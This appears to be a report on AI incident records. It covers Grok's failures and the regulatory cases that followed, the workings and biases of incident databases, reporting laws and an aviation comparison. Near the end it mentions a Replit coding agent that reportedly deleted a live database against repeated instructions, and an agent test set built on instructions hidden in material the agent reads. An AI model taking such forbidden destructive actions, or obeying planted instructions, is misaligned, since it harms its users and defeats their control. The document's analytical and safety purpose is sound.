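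| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 16 hours | Old code | Removed the code, restructured the system | None; the next failure involved images |
| Sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026 | About three weeks on X | Users who made illegal requests | Subscriber limit, then a block on some edits | Incomplete even for the same failure |

### Where the proceedings stand

Nearly a year after the images appeared, the main regulators investigating X have not reached a decision. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January 2026. When X announced its block on image editing, Ofcom called it a "welcome development" but continued investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The block applied to future edits, and Ofcom also had to determine whether X had broken the law before introducing it.

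On 3 February Ofcom concluded that xAI, Grok's maker, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Britain's Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography services and services where users can encounter one another's content. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes that many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside the act. Ofcom could pursue X only because Grok was posting on a social network, and it might have had no case if the same pictures had stayed in a private chat.

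Ofcom then did a follow-up check, which companies tend to skip. In February and March its researchers planned to examine X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom later found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. X fixed this immediately. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X might not have found it without an outside investigation.

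On 14 October, after that fix, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including abuse images and intimate images made without consent. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says Ofcom has made no finding on the child-protection duties it set aside. At the beginning of December, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which precedes a final decision. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the site.

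Ofcom has dealt with hateful posts on X separately. In May it accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content. In October Ofcom said that it was still concerned, although X was dealing with such content faster, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not announced a decision when Vergnolle wrote about the case on 3 December.

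In December 2025, X was fined €120 million under the same law over matters such as the blue check marks it sells, not over Grok. X is asking an EU court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the company, as Cook and Chan reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). A fine over Grok would probably lead to a similar dispute.

Other proceedings are less advanced or less visible. Britain's data protection regulator has opened an investigation. Vergnolle also cites a March 2026 report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. Lawsuits against xAI allege that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails" and trained its model on images of child abuse.

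### The EU ban on nudification tools

Without waiting for the investigations, European lawmakers added a ban to the EU's AI Act on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The Council, which represents the member states, approved the text on 29 June 2026, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on 2 December.

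The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban applies to apps made for this purpose and also to companies that put a system on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The second part matters most for general chatbots, because a company such as xAI can no longer answer that its tool has legitimate uses and that the users are to blame. It will need to show that its safeguards are reasonable, and regression tests run on every version would be good evidence.

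Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a national regulator said in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that the practical arrangements for enforcement, including how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would divide the work, were not yet fully defined. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' availability shows that no authority had blocked them in advance.

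Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule, since the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce such risks. The objection is persuasive for X, a very large platform, but weaker for chatbots that are not part of a social network and for small nudification sites, which do not have the same duties.

### One fault or several?

In February and again in May, Grok failed because somebody changed the system prompt without effective approval. The July failure also came from instructions to the model, but xAI apparently released those itself. The image failure did not depend on a rogue employee or old code. Grok therefore had at least three different technical faults, and no single repair to the model or the prompt would have removed them all.

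It makes more sense to look for a common cause in the organisation. Each change reached the public without an adequate check, but that is true of almost every software failure, so it explains little. The evidence about xAI and X is more specific.

Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report that Vergnolle cites. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or roughly 28 to 42 million per team member. A team that small could hardly test every new feature, monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and check that earlier fixes still worked. Other staff may have done some of this work, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

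X also failed to assess the risk in its published reports. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act assesses Grok. In one, X calls child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rates its spread as a "low risk item". If nobody at X was responsible for asking what Grok might do on the platform, that would help explain why the image tool wasn't stopped.

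Vergnolle goes further and argues that the safeguards were "removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. This explanation fits the July failure, when xAI was trying to make Grok less politically correct, and the image tool, which xAI promoted with a "spicy" mode. It does not fit the May failure well, since the company gained nothing from a chatbot that talked about South Africa in answer to unrelated questions.

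Grok's failures may be so well known because it answers in public, where thousands of people can see a bad reply within minutes. Another company's chatbot could fail just as often in private conversations and attract less attention. But public visibility cannot explain why the May review did not stop the July update, or why X left the image tool running for about three weeks.

These were most likely several faults, and weak control over changes and too little safety work probably let all of them through. This conclusion rests on company statements, leaked documents and outside observation, and a regulator with access to xAI's records might reach a different one. If it is right, the most useful fix would have been a single rule that no change to a prompt, code or a feature could be released until the tests were complete and someone outside the product team agreed.

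A period without failures after a repair is weak evidence that this kind of problem is gone. After the February failure, three more followed in about ten months. If failures kept occurring at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none would be 41% (e^(−0.9)) over the next three months and about 5% over ten. Four failures are too few for a precise rate, but a company in this position should not conclude that the problem is fixed after only three months without a failure.

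### Repeated incidents at other companies

Companies other than xAI also have repeated failures. A company survey in Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that, among companies with AI incidents, the share reporting several had risen, while confidence in their own response had fallen.

The survey may exaggerate the decline. Companies that use more AI will have more incidents even if each system is as safe as before, and companies that monitor their systems better will notice more incidents. Confidence can also fall because companies have become more realistic, since a company that has never had to withdraw a chatbot may overestimate how well it would do so. The answers are still not reassuring, because the companies had every reason to describe their own work favourably.

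A company can replace this self-assessment by measuring the time from the first harmful reply to its containment, the share of past failures that have a regression test, and the share of promised repairs that still work three months later. If it has had five failures and has working tests for only two of them, it can start by writing or fixing tests for the other three.

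## Recording a failure in an incident database or with a regulator

A company that has repaired its chatbot may also have to report the failure to a regulator, sometimes within days. Whether or not the company reports it, anyone can submit the failure to an incident database, and software may add it to another database from news reports. Developers and buyers search these databases to find out what went wrong, but the entries often leave out the facts they need most.

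### How reports become a numbered incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) keeps its sources separate from its own account of an event. Editors write a short summary of each incident and give it a number that links all the reports about it. When *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) described the new database, incidents deliberately had no titles, because descriptions change as people learn more, and companies and non-profit groups would have struggled to agree on titles. Incidents now have titles, but editors word them cautiously.

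Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. The form asks for the report's web address, title, author, date and full text. The submitter marks it as an incident or as an "issue", meaning a danger that has not yet led to a harmful event, and adds the incident's number if the database already has one. An editor then applies the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). There must be a specific event and an identifiable AI system, and somebody or something must have been harmed or nearly harmed. The harm must also be something that probably would not have happened in much the same way without that system. At least one source must support the essentials, but the editor does not decide whether every allegation is true.

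Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 became incident 1146. The entry's title includes the word "reportedly", and its date is 8 July, when the worst posts appeared. Editors prefer the date of the event itself and use the date of a lawsuit or article only if they cannot establish an earlier one. The entry lists xAI as the developer, which built the system, and as a deployer, which put it to use. It also lists Grok as a deployer, although the current rules put products in a separate field for systems. It lists X users, the Jewish community and the general public as the harmed parties.

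A later article, lawsuit or fine about the same event goes under the same incident number, so the 34 reports include coverage of xAI's explanation several days later. Some reports add little, such as an AI-translated version of a New York Times column already on the list and a round-up of late-night comedy.

Classification is optional. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels for the type of harm and 188 for the technical cause. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that nearly all records had the basic fields filled in, but the classifications were still incomplete. A program rather than an editor classified the Grok incident as unintentional "exposure to toxic content" after deployment.

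### What the Grok entry leaves out

A developer who wants to avoid the same failure needs to know what changed just before it and which tests the company had run. The Grok entry has no field for either. It also has no field for the model version, the number of users who received the update, the person who approved it, or the time between the first bad post and the fix. The label "post-deployment" adds nothing, since it applies to every failure of a released chatbot.

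Some of this information is in the attached articles. An NBC News report, for example, mentions that xAI had released a revamped Grok over the preceding weekend. But the entry's summary says only that X deleted some posts and that xAI "later announced new content filters". It omits the old code that xAI eventually blamed, so a developer who read only the summary would learn about filters for the harmful output but not about its alleged cause.

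The editors could add that explanation, but they cannot supply facts that nobody has published. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the company may not have all the facts, because its logs can be incomplete or lost. The company is still the best source, and it can publish its own account and submit it as a report. The account can give the version, the start and end times, the share of users affected and the tests that missed the fault.

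### AIM, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

Three other public records cover much of the same ground, but differ in how much people check.

AIM is the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, one language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm. The models then classify each article separately, and AIM uses the most common label. Another model uses three articles to write the title and summary and assign a severity. The OECD does not describe any step where a person approves an entry, and it does not independently verify the news reports.

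Errors in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* show the need for a human editor. In May 2026, it listed a Korean bank's fraud detector as an incident, although the detector had worked and saved customers about 8 billion won. The classifying model's output gave the reason that the AI had led to harm "(or prevention of harm)". The same page listed a medical trial as a hazard because the app might improve patients' care. Two mistakes on one page do not establish an error rate, but a human editor would have caught both quickly.

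The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope than the AIID. It covers "incidents and controversies" involving algorithms and automation as well as AI, including events that only potentially cause harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that both databases take submissions from the public, have editors review them and rely mainly on news and trade media. AIAAIC's entries have been less detailed than the AIID's. *Why We Need to Know More* shows that the AIID recorded start and end dates where AIAAIC recorded a year.

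The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify about 1,600 incidents from the AIID, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* Simon Mylius, who built the tool, told TIME that the AIID's lack of a comprehensive structure makes it "very, very difficult" to see patterns. The model summarises each incident and classifies it by type of risk. In a separate step, it rates the severity of ten kinds of harm using only the list of harms, so that an article's commentary does not affect the ratings. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the model's severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

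*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes a trial in which two human reviewers and eight AI models rated the same ten incidents. The reviewers' agreement with each other on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did worst on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of them agreed with the reviewers' final labels less often than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human level of agreement on every scale. But Opus had proposed the clarifications after reading the models' reasoning about these ten incidents, so it may do worse on new ones.

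All these records therefore depend heavily on journalists, and every gap in the AIID carries over to the MIT tracker. A failure that appears in both the AIID and the tracker counts as only one piece of evidence.

### Two failures under four definitions

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues quote the main definitions. The table applies four of them to a chatbot that posts hateful messages in public for a day, and to a chatbot company that leaves its users' conversations publicly accessible online, with no proof that anyone misused them.

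| Definition | What must have happened | Hateful posts | Open conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID: incident | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Yes | Probably not, if ordinary software caused the leak |
| OECD: incident | Actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Yes | Arguable; possibly a hazard |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of infrastructure; a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Probably not | Arguable |
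| California's SB 53: critical safety incident | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | No | No |

Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to look for more than an offensive reply, such as repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury. A day of public posts attacking Jews easily meets that standard. AIM's threshold is lower in practice. It listed an incident in which a Chinese accounting app upset a user by comparing clothes bought for the user's father to funeral dress.

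The European definition is harder to apply to the posts. Nobody died, and whether the posts broke a law protecting fundamental rights would depend on the country and the target. California's definition excludes them because it concerns catastrophes and loss of control over very powerful models.

The second case is difficult because the AIID's editors ask whether AI helped to cause the harm. Atherton and McGregor give a very similar example, in which conventional access controls expose the data of a company's AI program, and place it outside the database's scope. By that rule, the 300 million messages that a researcher could read in Chat & Ask AI's storage would not qualify. The rule is hard to reconcile with the database's entry on more than 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, because a share button, not the model, exposed them.

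The OECD and EU definitions do not require an identified victim if a company has broken a law that protects fundamental rights, and data protection is such a right in the EU. But both also require an AI system to have led to the violation, directly or indirectly. If private chats leak from an open database, a lawyer could argue that the chatbot contributed because users confided in it, or that the open database has nothing to do with AI.

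### When a fault recurs

If a chatbot answered 100 million messages a day and one reply in 100,000 encouraged self-harm, it would produce 1,000 such replies a day, or 365,000 a year. That yearly total is more than 200 times the number of incidents the MIT tracker has taken from the AIID. Counting each reply as an incident would make this one fault far outnumber all the others, while counting the fault as one incident would give it the same weight as a single bad reply.

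Some AI systems produce incidents in large numbers. The AIID's partial solution is the "variant", which McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as an earlier incident, with similar causes and similar harm. The database groups it under the first incident. It needs no press coverage of its own, so a user can add one from personal experience.

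Deciding whether to record related failures as separate incidents or as variants of one incident takes judgement. Grok gave "white genocide" answers in May 2025 and posted praise of Hitler in July, and xAI attributed the two failures to different causes. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has an entry for each and links them as similar incidents. The July entry has no variants, although Grok wrote many hateful posts.

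Cases with identifiable victims are harder to group. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco blame much the same weaknesses in ChatGPT for different deaths. An editor could treat the deaths as variants of one incident, but Atherton and McGregor allow a new incident where grouping would hide distinct people or places. Both choices are reasonable, so editors could record the same facts as one incident or several dozen. Paeth and colleagues describe the same dilemma in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped to accuse thousands of families of fraud.

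Subtle bias may never be recorded as an incident. If a study shows that a chatbot gives shorter advice to people who write in a dialect but identifies no particular event, the AIID's editors file it as an issue rather than an incident. The incident count can therefore include a single screenshot of a slur but leave out a measured disadvantage that affects millions of users.

AIM has the opposite problem, because it can split one event into several. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The fine for the Korean chatbot Luda came more than three months after its suspension, so this method could well have counted the fine as a second incident.

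Software could do part of the work of matching new reports to existing incidents. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, converted the text of 3,805 reports and 815 incidents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each new report, the program ranks existing incidents by how close their numbers are to the report's. Using the full text as well as the title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points, and more training data improved them further.

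This would save editors a lot of searching, but they would still have to decide whether to count reports as one event or several. The program measures similarity of wording and subject, and it always returns a ranked list, even if the event is new. Two articles about Grok and antisemitism may be close in meaning but describe failures a year apart.

### Reporting duties in December 2026

The law sets deadlines for some failures, but most of the rules written for AI cover only very serious events.

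| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any organisation responsible for the data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | A serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Probably not in practice |
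| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | The same events as in California | 72 hours | No, from 1 January 2027 |

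Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines for high-risk systems and for California. The Paypers, a financial technology news site, reports the New York deadline and the starting dates of both state laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version of the New York law covered only disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the final version uses California's definition.

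In the EU, the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, but this year's revision postponed the main rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so providers probably have nothing to report under it yet. A general chatbot would usually fall outside the duty anyway, because "high-risk" mostly means uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 35% of AIID incidents as high-risk, but its models performed worst on that classification.

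Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, a breach is any security failure that exposes, alters or destroys personal data. The company has to tell the regulator within 72 hours, even if no victim has come forward, and has to tell the people affected as well if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches. A company that plans to report every breach within 72 hours would meet either deadline.

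### Privacy failures and biased output compared

Companies have to report privacy failures that leak data far more often than they have to report biased output. The GDPR applies to a two-person startup as well as to OpenAI, and its risk threshold for reporting is low. American states have breach laws too, which is why Meta wrote to the attorneys general of Nebraska and Maine about the hijacked Instagram accounts. Companies have no comparable general duty to report a chatbot that insults members of a minority or gives them worse advice.

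Bias is reportable in narrower circumstances. A chatbot that screens job applicants and illegally rejects older people could cause a "serious incident" under the AI Act once the high-risk rules apply. Paeth and colleagues mention a law Colorado passed in 2024 that requires developers and deployers to report algorithmic discrimination. The state later postponed the law, which was written for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, not for offensive conversation.

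Many privacy failures also fall outside the duty to notify a regulator within three days. Scatter Lab trained Luda on private messages without proper consent, which was illegal but involved no security breach. A tracker that sends a user's question to an advertiser may be working as the website's owner configured it. A regulator can still punish both.

Of the two failures in the earlier table, the hateful posts enter the public databases, but the company probably has no duty to report them. The company has to report the exposed conversations to a privacy regulator, but the AIID may leave them out. Researchers who want to count both kinds of failure therefore need both sources, because AI incident records omit many leaks and breach notices omit almost all cases of bias.

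### Whether to require more reporting

AI governance researchers mostly favour incident reporting but agree less on how much of it should be compulsory. The main argument for a wider duty to report is that companies can see failures that journalists cannot. A dangerous reply in a private chat produces no news story unless the user or a relative speaks up. Aviation and other high-risk fields also collect reports of near misses, which reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Small harms can also add up, and a regulator that hears only about deaths will not notice a chatbot that makes thousands of people slightly more isolated.

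The main objection is that regulators could not read 365,000 reports about one fault, and trivial reports could hide the few that need action. Detailed reports may also contain users' conversations, which are hard to anonymise. If a duty to report begins when a company learns of a failure, companies also have a reason not to monitor their systems, because the company with the best monitoring has the most to report and looks the worst.

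*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, proposes combining compulsory and voluntary reports. That seems the right approach, because the objection about volume applies to reporting every bad reply, not every fault. A law could require an immediate report on each death or serious injury and one record per fault for lesser failures. Each record would include the fault's estimated rate, the number of users affected and the tests that missed it. Large companies can already produce such estimates, as OpenAI's replays of past conversations show.

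Small companies often cannot report failure rates, so this duty would have to start above a certain number of users. Regulators would also have to check some of the figures, since a company could report a low rate by using a grader that misses most failures.

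## Reading trends in incident records

Companies do not have to publish how often each fault occurs, so people who want to know whether AI is getting safer usually count entries in the public incident databases. These counts are rising steeply, but they can rise even while chatbots get safer, because a failure is counted only if somebody notices, publishes and records it.

### The totals

The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly figure stayed under 100 until 2022. If incidents occurred independently, chance would typically produce a difference of about 24 between two such years, so a rise of 129 must have some other cause. The cause could be more failures, more use, more press coverage or more work by the editors.

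AIM, the OECD's incident monitor, counted 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, and averaged 326 a month over six months. In an average month it logs almost as many incidents as the AIID did in all of 2025. AIM's count is higher mainly because it collects news automatically in many languages, includes milder harms and can split one event into several, while human editors check every AIID entry. AIM's total also includes errors, so it is not ten times as complete as the AIID.

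Both counts are rising, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because both depend on journalists. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, both totals will go up even if nothing else changes.

The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which can happen even while the number of incidents rises. If 400 of 10,000 AI events in the news are incidents one year and 600 of 20,000 the next, incidents have risen by half, but their share has dropped from 4% to 3%. The share partly corrects for growing press interest in AI. However, it also falls when reporters write more about data centres and share prices, so a falling share does not show that AI is safer.

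A survey can avoid depending on news coverage by asking the same kind of respondent each time. In the AI Index's company survey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, although incidents became more frequent among those that had any. The survey left out China and did not ask chatbot users, but its steady rate is a reason not to treat the rise in AIID incidents as a rise in risk everywhere.

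### Incidents per unit of use

The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, with the same risk per use and the same share of failures recorded, the database would have had 466 incidents that year. It had 362, so recorded incidents per use would have fallen by about 22% (1.55/2 ≈ 0.78). This result depends heavily on the doubling, which is only an assumption.

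| Growth in use, 2024 to 2025 | Change in recorded incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|
| None | +55% |
| 30% | +20% |
| 55% | 0 |
| 100% | −22% |
| 200% | −48% |

The share of failures that reach the database can change too:

recorded incidents = use × failures per unit of use × share of failures recorded

If use doubled, the 55% rise in recorded incidents could mean that failures per unit of use fell by 38% or rose by about 4%. The first figure assumes that the share of failures recorded rose by a quarter, and the second that it fell by a quarter. Nobody has measured that share.

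Knowing a chatbot's total use would not be enough to interpret a trend in failures, because some uses are much riskier than others. For example, a chatbot might receive 100 million messages a day, with all ten of its serious failures occurring among the 10 million messages about users' personal troubles. If programmers are sending another 100 million messages a day a year later and nothing else has changed, failures per message will have halved, but the risk to someone writing about personal troubles will be the same.

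Calculating a useful incident rate requires the number of conversations for each product and version, broken down by subject, length, language and the user's age group. The chatbot companies hold most of these data. They sometimes announce how many people use a product each week, but that figure counts a person who asks for one recipe the same as a person who talks to the chatbot for five hours a day. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on an index of how much AI developers disclose fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about what happens after release.

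### How 148 entries came about

*AI Incident Roundup*, by AIID editor Daniel Atherton (2026), lists 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026. Only 56 of them have recorded dates in those three months. Two are dated January 2020, including a British father's loss of £140,000 in a cryptocurrency scam.

Another 41 of the new entries concern events in 2025, and four concern events in 2024. If the yearly totals count incidents by event date, this batch alone would raise the 2025 total to 403 and the 2024 total to 237, and the increase between the two years from 55% to 70%. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the AIID series, also warns that figures for past years keep changing. A fair comparison has to allow the same time for adding late reports to each year. Otherwise the most recent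 months will look safer than they were, because their incidents are not in the database yet.

Fifteen of the 148 entries are about fake or manipulated media in Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Reports of fakes around its election led Atherton to read the local press and then go back through older stories that foreign media had ignored. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a country, at a company or in a given period.

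Only 11 entries are in the group for chatbots and the risks of self-harm, violence or damage to relationships. Nine name ChatGPT or its GPT-4o model, and one names Character.AI. All ten of these events happened before May 2026, and eight of the ChatGPT events happened in 2025. The stabbing at a Finnish school in May 2025 did not receive an incident number until about a year later. The eleventh event happened in June 2026, but its title mentions an AI-generated video rather than a chatbot. The 11 entries are therefore a poor guide to the chatbot harms of that summer.

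The group also leaves out chatbot failures that Atherton filed elsewhere. For example, the takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot are under agents and cybersecurity, and a case in which Grok reportedly made images from redacted photographs of women and children is under sexual abuse. The number of "chatbot incidents" therefore depends on how somebody sorts the incidents.

The previous *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 109 new entries from February to April, nine of them in a similar chatbot group. In the next quarter, new entries rose by 36% overall and by 22% in the chatbot group. These percentages measure how many entries the editors added. During the earlier period, Atherton was searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for missed incidents, and found advertisements from 2023 and 2024 that used fake videos of Croatian and Bulgarian public figures.

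### English-language news and famous products

Stanford HAI describes the AIID as skewed towards English-language media and highly visible incidents, and the Balkan and Kosovo searches were attempts to correct this. A chatbot that insults people in Albanian may make one local headline, while the same insult in English can appear in dozens of newspapers within a day. The correction is uneven because it depends on which region an editor has time to search. The roundup for February to April includes a minor Chinese case, in which Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao reportedly insulted a user who had asked for help with code, but there must be many similar cases that nobody has submitted.

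Famous products attract attention in a similar way. If a man consults ChatGPT before a crime, reporters put the name in the headline, but they may call an obscure app only "an AI chatbot" or not mention it at all. Lawyers also have more reason to sue a rich company, and a lawsuit produces documents and news stories that editors use to build an entry.

ChatGPT's nine entries do not make it the most dangerous chatbot, because the count does not account for how many people use it. Suppose chatbot A has 500 million users and nine entries, and chatbot B has ten million users and one entry. A has 0.018 entries per million users and B has 0.1, more than five times as many. That does not prove B is worse, since a single entry could easily be chance and B's users may be younger or lonelier. It would also be wrong to conclude that ChatGPT is safe, because the nine entries describe alleged harms that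 its developer has to take seriously whatever the rate.

A single source that reports many incidents can distort a record. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of failures and weaknesses in AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answering. Of the 336 records in which an agent based on generative AI had acted, 24% involved actual harm rather than a demonstration. One security website was the first source for 75 of these 336 records. Excluding them raises the share with actual harm to 31%, and excluding records from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, even though the agents' behaviour has not changed.

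The registry also can't show whether autonomous agents cause harm more often than simple assistants, because the two sets of records come from different sources. Actual harm appears in 8% of the records about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records came from researchers demonstrating weaknesses in a laboratory, while half of the autonomous-agent records came from attacks and accidents in real use. Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to rank companies or estimate failure rates from their data.

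### The comparison with aviation

Aviation has collected incident reports for much longer. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, encourages reporting by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. The system received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

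Even with so many reports from people who were present, NASA does not claim to know how often incidents occur. In a note on its statistics up to 1993, printed in the same issue of its safety bulletin as the article *Lost Com*, NASA explained that the reports are voluntary and not a valid statistical sample. It cannot say what share of all incidents they cover, or whether that share has changed.

The number of reported aviation incidents rose from 13,612 in 1987 to 24,953 in 1989, but it is hard to believe that flying became 83% more dangerous in two years. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, almost certainly because the pandemic had grounded so many flights. By 2023 they were nearly back to their 2019 level. A reader who knew nothing about air traffic would think that safety had greatly improved and then worsened again.

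NASA also knew of biases in who reported. Pilots filed about 96% of reports and controllers 3%, so the database contained far more pilot errors than controller errors. This doesn't show that pilots make more mistakes, just as the nine ChatGPT entries don't show that ChatGPT is the worst chatbot. Computers at control centres were good at detecting when an aircraft strayed from its altitude or course and came too close to another, and NASA received a disproportionate number of reports about such events.

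The reports can establish a minimum number of incidents. Between 1987 and 1992, people reported 29,434 cases of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude. NASA concluded that at least that many had occurred, and probably many more, which may be all a regulator needs to know before acting. NASA had to count incidents rather than reports, since the 30,303 reports it received in 1993 described only 24,348 incidents. The minimum also depends on the reports being accurate, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says the agency does not verify them. Counts from the AIID require the same caution because its entries often rest on allegations.

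NASA once tried to measure the rate of aviation safety events directly. It asked pilots how many safety events they had experienced and how many hours and flights they had flown, a kind of figure on use that AI incident records lack. But the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found serious deficiencies in the project, including no sign of a plan for analysing the survey data, and recommended that nobody use the public version of the data to calculate rates or trends.

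A similar survey could ask a random sample of chatbot users how many conversations they had last month and how many included an insult or dangerous advice. It would reach people whose experiences never make the news, but it would miss subtle bias. Many users would also misremember, so the researchers would need to check a small trial against actual chat logs, with the users' permission, before trusting the answers.

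### What the records are good for

The FAA advises against using the aviation reports for trends but calls them potentially "very effective for identifying hazards". One report can be enough to prompt a fix, even if nobody knows how common the problem is. After NASA passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge the painted X on a closed area and move it. Another warning led the FAA to correct a chart that showed aircraft circling a navigation beacon in the wrong direction. NASA had sent 7,436 such alerts by the end of 2023.

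AI incident records can be used in much the same way. A well-documented entry shows that a failure can happen in a released product, which refutes a company's claim that it could not. Several entries can point to a shared weakness. The two roundups include a case in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a Californian man's delusions before a suicide attempt, and another in which Gemini allegedly reinforced the delusions of a Florida man who later died by suicide. Because these cases involve products from rival companies, they suggest that every developer should test for this failure, although two cases cannot show how common it is.

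Developers can also turn an entry into a test. In one entry, ChatGPT allegedly discouraged a pastor in Florida from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. A developer could write 300 conversations in which people describe symptoms of an embolism and hope to hear that they are harmless, then count how often the chatbot fails to recommend urgent care. In another entry, Grok reportedly revealed the legal name and birth date of a performer who worked under a stage name. Testers could check for this failure using invented people whose legal names appear only in documents the chatbot can search.

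Kumar and colleagues looked for gaps in existing tests by comparing their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker has hidden instructions in material the agent reads. But 92 of the registry's failures involved no attacker, and 87 of those did actual harm. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database after people had repeatedly told it not to change anything. An agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still do this. The registry doesn't have to be representative for this comparison to work, because even a few real failures of an untested kind are enough to show a gap.

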